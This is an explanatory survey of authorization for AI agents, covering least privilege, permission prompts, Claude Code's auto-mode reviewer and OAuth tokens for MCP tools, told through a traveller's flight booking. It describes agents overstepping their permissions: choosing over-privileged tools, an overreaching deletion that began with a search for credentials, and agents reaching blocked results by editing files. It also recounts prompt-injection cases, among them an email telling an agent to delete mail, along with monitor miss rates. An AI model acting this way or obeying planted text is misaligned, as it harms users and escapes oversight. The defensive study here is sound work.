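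Asking Ana needs the least access, but she has to answer a question. Of the other two plans, one exposes her appointments and the other her correspondence, so neither needs strictly less access than the other. Ana may well care which is exposed, but the assistant can't learn her preference by counting the methods each plan uses. "Book a flight" therefore has no single least privilege until someone has chosen how to do it. The same difficulty arises when researchers test agents. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the reviewers of one benchmark discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tool carried more privilege.

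Agents often choose tools with more privilege than they need, even when the comparison is clear. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a lower-privilege tool would have sufficed. Six of the 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. The paper recommends that agents weigh privilege while planning, instead of running into it later as a limit.

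An attacker can influence the plan too. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly computes the smallest set of permissions for the altered plan. The attack succeeds unless the user questions why a reply requires permission to delete mail.

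### Matching permissions to the task

A check against the original request might catch such additions. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) puts this check in the authorization server, which issues the agent's credentials. Normally the server receives only the agent's request. In this design, a trusted intermediary also sends it the user's own words, and a language model checks whether each requested tool fits them.

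The ASTRA dataset uses 12 MCP servers, with 10 to 90 tools each. GPT-4o wrote tasks that require one, two or three tools from the same server but don't ask for those tools directly. The dataset pairs these tasks with correct and incorrect tool requests. Most of the incorrect requests are for another tool on the same server, which makes them harder to spot.

Their first matcher has a model describe the ideal tool for the task, then measures how closely the real tools' descriptions resemble it. It approved only 55% of the tools that single-tool tasks needed. The second asks the model directly whether the requested tool is suitable, and did much better on simple tasks:

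| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools it approved | Approved tools that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 81% |

The errors compound, because a task usually fails if any necessary tool is missing. Measured per task, the rate of wrongly withheld access reached 78% for tasks with three tools. Ana's errand needs at least three: one to search for flights, one to buy the ticket and one to create the event.

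The wording of the request makes a large difference. On tasks from Toucan, a public dataset whose requests often read like a list of steps, the same matcher approved 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably also do better. But the matcher would still check only the tool's name and description, not the arguments of the call. If it approves `book_flight`, it approves a €900 ticket as well as a €389 one. The company that runs the tool usually writes the description, and a dishonest company could word it to suit many tasks.

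### Predicting the user's choices

A model can't infer all of Ana's limits from her request. If a travel agency asks for her passport number, whether the assistant should supply it depends only on her preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict such choices from earlier ones.

In the study, 205 people in the United States were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, in areas such as travel, health and finance. They could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time, or never share. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. The prediction system combines a language model, which is shown the user's past decisions as examples, with data on what people with similar habits chose.

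The predictions were wrong 14.9% of the time. With no history for the user, the error rate was 33.1%, but decisions from one to four earlier requests raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. When the system made only its more confident predictions and left the rest to the user, the error rate fell to 5.6%. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) similarly finds that personal history greatly improves agreement with some users, and recommends referring uncertain cases to the user.

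An error here means a mismatch with what the participant chose, and participants often chose badly. At least once, 97% of them shared data that the task didn't require. When they mistakenly thought data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A system that imitated them perfectly would also share unnecessary data, without giving them another chance to notice. The participants were also answering questions about imaginary trips. They withheld passport information in 54% of cases, but some would surely share it if they actually wanted to fly.

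Wu and colleagues' method is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether Ana would mind, but it can't establish whether the agency needs the number. Their predictor would work best after another check has removed unnecessary requests.

### Changing the policy during the task

A policy fixed at the start can prevent the assistant from finishing the task. For example, the search may show that a partner airline sells the €389 seat through its own booking tool, which the grant doesn't mention. Zhou and Zhang conclude that an initial grant must leave room for discovery and still limit the actions that follow. MCP's advice to developers is to start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary.

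In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of a fixed policy. Before the agent reads any outside material, their system turns the user's request into a sequence of tool calls and a checklist for each call's arguments. If a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist blocks a planted instruction to book one from London to New York, even though both bookings use the same tool.

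When the agent departs from the sequence, DRIFT checks what the new call would do. It allows calls that only read data. If a call would change data or contact a third party, a language model judges whether it fits the original request. If so, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, it asks the user. A separate component strips tool results of instructions that conflict with the request.

Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily misled model, and tested each version on AgentDojo:

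| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| The same, with revisions | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with planted instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but also prevented about a third of the work. The losses were mainly in tasks with three or more steps, which supports the view that the plan failed because it couldn't foresee those steps. Allowing the plan to be revised recovered most of the lost work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, every defence Li and colleagues tried did poorly, including their own. Since most real tasks are open-ended, results on AgentDojo probably overstate how well all of these systems would work in practice.

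The rise from 2.1% to 5.4% comes from letting a model approve revisions. The agent has already read text written by strangers when it proposes a revision, and that text may influence the proposal. Progent, by contrast, requires approval for any change that widens the policy. DRIFT also allows reading automatically, which is too permissive for Ana, who limited the assistant to booking confirmations.

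Zhou and Zhang distinguish between supplying a fact and having the authority to permit something. The airline's website can establish that the fare has risen to €420, but only Ana can raise her limit. If her grant covers any seller of flights to Lisbon under €400, the assistant could switch to the partner airline's tool without asking her. If the grant names only one airline, she has to approve the change.

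### When the model misreads the request

The main objection to this approach is that a language model must interpret the request at some point, and it may misread the request or follow text it shouldn't. Strictly enforcing the policy doesn't correct these errors. If the policy model decides that "add it to my calendar" includes inviting Ana's sister, the software will allow the invitation.

Restricting what the policy model reads removes most of the danger from planted text. Planted text can still get in when users paste other people's words into their requests. If Ana copies a hotel's email into the chat, the email reaches the policy model as part of her request. The restriction also doesn't prevent the model from misreading a request that contains no planted text.

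A person can review the policy instead. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed Progent's policies and their expansions, but that person was taking part in a security experiment. In a study by Wu and colleagues, participants accepted most requests for data they wrongly believed necessary, despite a warning that the assistant might ask for too much. Reviewing regular expressions is harder than judging such requests. None of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner surveyed fully combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

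The most dependable safeguard is an outer limit that the policy model can't change. Software allows a call only if the derived policy and the outer limit both allow it, so a bad derived policy can't permit calls beyond the limit. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes an outer limit for each job role, a classifier that narrows it for each task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions. For example, an employer might ban any agent from having permission both to read private mail and to post on the web.

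*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a model predicts the permissions a task will need. The host software checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on permissions before any project files or tool results are available. Later grants, including those to sub-agents, cannot exceed it. This protects against text that arrives afterwards, but if the model misread the request, the ceiling contains the same mistake.

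Even an independent ceiling catches only large errors. Suppose Ana's employer caps travel bookings at €1,000, and the model takes "at most €400" to mean €400 each way. The limit then becomes €800 for a return ticket, which passes the check. Ana could prevent this mistake by entering her limit in a field labelled "total price", which software can copy into the policy without using a model. Other terms, such as whether the assistant may look through her old emails for her dates, are harder to put in a form, and the assistant may have to ask her about those.

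## Asking the user: prompts, standing rules and automatic review

Suppose the airline offers Ana's assistant travel insurance for €10, which would bring the total with her €389 ticket to just under €400. Her grant covers one flight and doesn't mention insurance. The software around the assistant can ask her, apply a rule she set earlier (such as "never buy extras"), or have a second language model judge whether insurance fits her request. Developers call the last option automatic review. Asking takes up Ana's attention, and a rule helps only if she has already written one that fits. Automatic review avoids both problems, but the reviewing model may be wrong about what she wants.

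### What products offered in 2026

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. They connected test accounts and folders where they could, tried each permission setting in a fresh session and then revoked access. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model they could hardly see or control.

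ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give approval in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Anyone who chose that setting would expect a prompt, although an unsent draft does little harm. Automatic review in Codex was more transparent, and was off until the user turned it on. The setting covered every tool in the session, so a user could not have a model review file edits while personally approving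 emails.

Five of the 21 research proposals in the survey combine low effort for the user with deterministic enforcement, but none of those five specifies its rules formally. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, whereas most of the commercial agents allowed this.

The products have changed since those tests. Claude Code, which was not one of the five, has an automatic review setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan have started in it since version 2.1.283. A project's settings file cannot turn it on, so downloading somebody else's code does not loosen the checks. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would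 become the default in most Claude apps the following week. People who use Claude today are therefore more likely to have a model reviewing its actions than to see the prompts that Michael and Roesner saw in spring.

### Prompt fatigue

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people stop reading prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, but that figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve.

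Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

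The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database is at risk. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

People also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. A product that prompts too often can therefore protect its users less than one that prompts rarely.

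Turan makes a similar argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Beyond some point, sending more actions to a tired person makes the system less safe. An attacker can exploit this by triggering many harmless prompts before the harmful one. Turan concludes that the software should limit how many actions it refers to a person, even if it is unsure about more than that.

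Even users who pay attention can miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked agents' work by running tests and inspecting outputs, but they often never produced the evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Similarly, if Ana's assistant picks a flight on the wrong weekend and its prompt reads "Book flight, €389?" without the date, she might read the prompt carefully and still approve the wrong flight.

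### Yan's test of standing rules

If people tire of prompts, they could set standing rules beforehand, while they are still paying attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with prompts and automatic review. The study ran in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The assigned task required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

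Participants worked under one of three conditions:

- **Prompts:** They allowed or denied every action.
- **Automatic review:** A model had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight went ahead automatically and participants decided on the other ten.
- **Standing rules:** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

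| | Prompts | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than prompts and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Participants completed most of the required actions in all three conditions. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but once Yan included the time needed to set the rules, the saving was too small to distinguish from chance.

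Most participants put off the decisions the rules were supposed to settle. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this condition led to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

Choosing "ask" often made sense, partly because Yan's categories were too broad. Ana might want her assistant to pay for a taxi but not for a lounge pass, and a single rule about spending money can't distinguish between them. Participants also couldn't know in advance what would happen in the simulated day. Every action that accessed private information turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but 23 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10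 chose "never".

### What Yan's design cannot isolate

In the automatic review condition, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so a person decided on every one. The condition therefore shows how people answer after a model has removed most of the harmless prompts, not whether a model can safely decide alone. The results could be better or worse in a product where the model blocks or allows actions without asking.

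The experiment also compared standing rules and prompts as complete systems, so it can't separate the effects of when people decided, how general their decisions were and how many prompts followed. It is especially hard to say why people with standing rules approved more when asked. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan did not test this.

Part of the difference could be a selection effect. Participants who chose "never" for private data received no prompts about it, and they would probably have been the most likely to refuse. But this can't explain all of the difference. If those participants and the ones with "allow" rules had received the missing prompts and refused every one, the approval rate would still have been 133 out of 245, or 54%, which is higher than in either of the other conditions.

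Recruitment is another weakness, because Yan first assigned people to conditions at random but then recruited more for the standing rules alone. In the initial sample, which had only 16 people with standing rules, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between standing rules and prompts remained statistically reliable, but the one between standing rules and automatic review did not.

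Whether an approved action counts as overreach is also debatable. If Ana agrees to the insurance, her approval extends the grant, and she may be glad to have the insurance. Participants were spending imaginary money on an imaginary trip. In every condition, most of them approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. However, some approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. In 56 cases, participants with standing rules were asked to approve an overreach action after saying in a questionnaire that the assistant should never do that kind of thing. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

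Participants who saw every action refused 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants had nothing else to do, faced at most 18 prompts and read descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions". Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and had to interpret shell commands. Short, plainly worded prompts probably explain some of the gap, but the tasks differed too much to estimate their effect.

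### Sorting tools by their consequences

Enforcing a rule such as "never delete anything" requires software that can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a proxy that sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the server lists its tools, a model reads each tool's name, description and parameters and labels the tool's likely consequences. The proxy then checks each call against the user's rules and applies the strictest one that matches.

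Three people independently labelled 120 tools, many of which Yan had chosen because they were ambiguous or risky. Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It identified the main type of action for 90.0% of them and matched the complete set of action labels for 69.0%. It did better than simpler methods, matching the complete set for 72.5% of all 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for a keyword search.

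Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. When the proxy sent uncertain cases to the user, the share of prohibited tools that could run without review fell only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, its action labels varied for half of them.

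These errors did not affect the experiment because Yan had fixed every label by hand. They would matter in a real product, especially since the classifier relies on descriptions written by the tool's provider. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the classifier is too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself. Like El Helou and colleagues' matcher, the classifier judges tools rather than individual calls, so it can't enforce a price limit.

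### Letting a model decide

Auto mode reviews individual calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the steps:

1. Tools that can only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without review.
2. For other actions, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
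4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the review and keeps text planted on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. Auto mode is meant to block actions such as searching for other credentials after a login error, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

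Anthropic published these error rates with the design:

| Test | Actions | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

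In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer found something that looked like approval and did not check whether it covered an action with such large effects. It could make the same mistake with Ana's insurance, since a request to book a flight might seem to cover anything sold on the same page.

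In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode for this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. The user's aim was clear in each, but the requests varied in how precisely they identified the target, how far the effects could spread and how risky the job was. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones.

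Of the 115 missed actions, 51 never reached the reviewing model. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, so an agent can sometimes get the same result by changing a file instead of running a command. The model missed 70.3% of the actions that did reach it. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and a language model labelled the correct answers, with some human verification. The result shows that auto mode's error rate depends heavily on how clear the request is, but it does not mean that auto mode misses four in five dangerous actions in ordinary use.

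Anthropic's figures from August are much better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the company's 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked. But these commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to classify than the requests in Ji and colleagues' test. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the reviewer with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

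Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, included Codex's automatic review. In 72 scenarios, each run ten times, text from outside tried to make the agent do something harmful:

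| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with few or no checks | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so their result is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Codex's review made a larger difference, preventing about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between the companies is less informative because Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, and OpenAI released a new version of Codex's review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

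Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. That judgment seems fair for routine work, where the realistic alternative is a person who has stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

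### Showing the plan first

A prompt can cover a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference may reflect taste, since a developer can dislike a safe plan. But it suggests that people still exercise judgment when a prompt concerns something they care about.

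Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much in stopping the problematic actions that still occurred. Stopping them depended partly on whether people recognized that they needed to make a decision. No strategy was best on every measure.

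Zhu and Cai point out that approving a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later call. For example, Ana could approve "find a flight under €400, buy it and add it to the calendar" and still end up with a ticket for the wrong Friday.

Checks along the way can catch such errors before the agent builds on them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation during a long task. Among 48 participants, confirmation at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it to a single check at the end. An interruption can save time overall if it prevents the agent from having to redo many steps.

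Even a perfectly reliable reviewing model would sometimes have to ask the user for a fact that only the user knows. In an example from *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), somebody emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and nothing in the inbox may show whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger. The system described in the paper, also called Janus, lets researchers compare ways of involving the user. Brigham and colleagues tested six designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input substantially improved privacy and security, and help from a model could make the decisions less tiring, but no design worked best in every context. Because the users were simulated, the tests can show what happens if people tire of prompts, but not how quickly real people tire of them.

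### Which actions still merit a prompt

A simple calculation helps to decide whether a prompt is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, *d* the chance that they would notice and refuse it, *L* the loss if it went ahead and *c* the cost of interrupting them. If the action would otherwise go ahead, and setting aside the times when a user refuses something they wanted, asking is worthwhile when

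$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose one in ten of the assistant's unclear choices is wrong and Ana would catch 60% of the errors when prompted. A prompt about the €10 insurance then saves her 60 cents on average, which is hardly worth an interruption. A prompt about a non-refundable €389 ticket saves about €23. If she has already answered 50 prompts and now catches only 5% of errors, the ticket prompt saves only about €2. An important prompt is therefore less useful when many unimportant ones come before it.

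When a prompt isn't worthwhile, the software still has to allow or refuse the action. It can decline the insurance, because Ana never requested it and can buy it later. It can also refuse anything she has ruled out. Her grant doesn't allow the assistant to send anything, so a request to email her sister should fail without a prompt, which she might approve out of habit.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It favours making other actions reversible, for example by saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown in which to cancel a reversible action. This would suit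 a calendar event, but not a message containing someone's home address, because the disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

Ana should therefore give most of her attention to money and private information. She should see a prompt before the assistant spends more than €400 or gives her passport number to a travel agency she hasn't used before. The prompt should show the airline, the dates, the total price and whether she can get a refund. The enforcement point should take these details from the booking instead of the assistant's description of it.

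The enforcement point should also wait for Ana's answer before allowing the action. In AuthorizationBench, agents that overstepped and asked the user something usually asked too late, and Zhu and Cai describe asking after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. If the €420 seat is selling fast and the airline offers a free hold, the assistant could place the hold before asking. Ana would have time to read the prompt, and if she never answered, the hold would expire without charge.

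Her answers could also improve the rules. If she keeps approving payments to the same airline, the software could propose a rule for that airline alone and ask her to confirm it, as Yan suggests. Such a rule is narrower than "allow spending" but, unlike "ask", wouldn't require a prompt for every payment. It would still need a price limit and an end date, because her approval of several cheap flights doesn't mean she would approve an expensive one next year.

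## Tokens that carry a user's authority to tools

Ana's rules and approvals take effect in the app that runs her assistant, and her calendar company can't see them. The company needs evidence that she agreed before it lets the assistant into her account. That evidence is usually an access token, a string of characters that the assistant's software attaches to each request. OAuth lets the software obtain a token without holding Ana's password. Zagidulin and Caballero report that almost every production system uses OAuth 2.0, which dates from 2012, with later standards added to close its security gaps.

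### Connecting the assistant to Ana's calendar

Three pieces of software take part. The client makes requests for the assistant, the tool server gives access to the calendar, and the authorization server logs Ana in, asks for her consent and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure:

1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply states where to find the authorization server and usually which scopes the call needs.
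2. The client looks up the authorization server's settings. It also creates a long random string, called the verifier, and keeps it secret.
3. The client opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the client's identity, the scope, the tool server's address and a hash of the verifier.
4. Ana logs in, reads that the assistant wants to manage her events, and agrees.
5. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
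6. The client sends the code and the verifier directly to the authorization server. The server hashes the verifier, checks that the result matches the hash it received earlier, and returns an access token.
7. The client calls `create_event` with the token in the request's header.
8. The tool server checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, which server it is for and what its scope covers. Then it creates the event.

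The request that opens Ana's browser might contain these values, with short names in place of web addresses:

```text
response_type         = code
client_id             = travel-assistant
redirect_uri          = travel-assistant/callback
scope                 = events
resource              = calendar-tools
code_challenge        = E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
code_challenge_method = S256
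```

The language model plays no part in this exchange, so it never has to see the password, the code or the token.

Ana's token permits everything in the calendar service's `events` scope, including the deletions she ruled out, so the assistant's own policy still has to block deletions. A client should request the scopes listed in the tool server's refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client should request every scope the server advertises. The advertised list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but if a server is carelessly configured to advertise every scope, clients will request them all.

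### Protecting the code and the token

The one-time code travels through Ana's browser, where another program might intercept it. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a stolen code useless by itself. It relies on the hash that the client sent at the start:

$$\text{challenge} = \text{base64url}(\text{SHA-256}(\text{verifier}))$$

SHA-256 is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and base64url only rewrites the result in characters that are safe in a web address. So a thief who has the authorization code and the challenge can't work out the verifier, which the authorization server requires before it issues a token.

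The access token needs separate protection. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. Anyone who holds one can use it, as with the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file. Zagidulin and Caballero consider bearer tokens dangerous anywhere in an agent system, because they tend to end up in logs and agents' context windows.

An audience restriction limits the damage from a stolen token by specifying which server the token is for. Every other server should refuse it. Proof of possession goes further by tying the token to a cryptographic key. With DPoP, the client uses the key to sign a short statement of each request's HTTP method and address. With mutual TLS, the token works only with the client's security certificate. Somebody who copies the token from a log lacks the key or certificate needed to use it. Zagidulin and Caballero add that a component outside the agent should hold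 the key, since a clever prompt may get an agent to reveal any secret it can read.

RFC 9700, the IETF's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, requires some of these measures and only recommends others. It requires PKCE for public clients, such as phone apps, which can't keep a permanent secret, and recommends it for other clients. Zagidulin and Caballero, however, list PKCE as mandatory for every client.

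| Measure | What it prevents | RFC 9700 | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKCE | Use of an intercepted code | Required for public clients, recommended for others | Required |
| Exact match of the client's return address | Delivery of the code to an attacker's page | Required, with an exception for apps on the user's own device | Required |
| Audience restriction | Use of one service's token at another | Recommended | Required |
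| New refresh token after each use | Long use of a stolen refresh token | Required for public clients, unless a key protects the token | Required for public clients |
| Proof of possession | Use of a stolen access token | Recommended | Not required |

A refresh token lets the client get new access tokens without involving Ana. This suits long tasks, but it can let access continue past her time limit. If her access token expires after an hour and the client can keep renewing it, the assistant may still have access to her calendar next month.

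Proof of possession stops a thief from using a stolen token, but a misled assistant still has access to the component that signs its requests. DPoP's signature also doesn't cover the content of a request. An MCP client normally sends all its tool calls to one address with the same HTTP method, so the signed statement doesn't show whether a call creates an event or deletes one.

### Identifying the assistant as well as Ana

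A service that wants to know both whose authority applies and who is using it can rely on token exchange, the subject of RFC 8693. The client sends the authorization server two credentials, one for Ana as the "subject" and one for the assistant as the "actor". The server checks both and issues a new token. Its contents might be:

```json
{
  "iss":   "calendar-login",
  "sub":   "ana",
  "act":   {"sub": "travel-assistant"},
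  "aud":   "calendar-tools",
  "scope": "events",
  "exp":   1796720400
}
```

The authorization server is the issuer (`iss`). Ana is the subject (`sub`), and the `act` field identifies the assistant as the party acting for her. The audience (`aud`) is the calendar's tool server. The expiry time (`exp`) is written in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 09:00 UTC on 8 December 2026, when Ana's 24 hours end. The authorization server signs these fields, so the assistant can't change one without invalidating the signature.

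A token Ana copied from her own calendar app would have no `act` field, and its scope would be whatever that app needed. The calendar company could not apply stricter rules to the assistant than to Ana. With the exchanged token, it could, for example, let Ana delete events but refuse deletions by any agent.

The `act` field is only as reliable as the authorization server's check on the assistant. If several assistants share a login, the field can't show which of them created an event.

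### Carrying the €400 limit

None of these tokens contains a price. An airline could invent a scope for purchases of up to €400, but it would need another for €410. Rich Authorization Requests, defined in RFC 9396 (2023), solve this by letting a client ask for permission in structured data. The standard's own example is a bank payment of €123.50 to a particular merchant. Ana's assistant might send the airline's authorization server this request:

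```json
{"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "flight_purchase",
  "actions": ["buy"],
  "destination": "LIS",
  "max_total": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "400.00"},
  "max_purchases": 1
}]}
```

The authorization server can show Ana these terms in plain language before she agrees, and then include them in the token. When the assistant tries to buy a ticket, the airline's server compares the full price, including any card fee, with `max_total`. The server also has to count the purchases made with the token.

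Most of the work therefore falls to the airline, which has to define what a `flight_purchase` request may contain, build the consent page and enforce each field. An authorization server must reject any type it doesn't recognise, so a request that works at one airline may fail at another. MCP's specification doesn't include Rich Authorization Requests among the standards it builds on, so an assistant that uses only what MCP prescribes will need another way to enforce the €400 limit, such as a policy in the host app.

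### What MCP's newest version changes

In the newest MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, authorization is still optional, and the authorization rules apply only to tool servers that clients reach over the web. A server on Ana's own computer should instead take its credentials from its local environment, such as a key in a settings file, and it may have no consent page or audience check.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in this version of MCP and notes that none introduces a new concept. Several address problems that arise because many companies are involved. An assistant may have to work with dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious one could try to trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. Clients must now check a code's issuer whenever the reply states it. They also must not reuse one authorization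 server's credentials at another.

The new version also clarifies what happens when a token's scopes are too narrow for a call. The tool server replies with the scopes that the call needs, and the client can send Ana back to the authorization server to request them. The tool server may consider the call's arguments, so an airline could require an extra scope for expensive tickets. The client should request its earlier scopes again along with the new ones to avoid losing them. As a result, the assistant's access will tend to grow over a long task, even if it no longer needs the permissions it started with.

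### Why a tool server must not forward a token

Suppose a small software company runs the tool server, but a larger provider hosts Ana's calendar. The client gives the tool server a token, and the tool server then has to call the provider. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the tool server from forwarding the same token, though that would be the quickest design. The tool server must use a separate token issued by the provider's authorization server.

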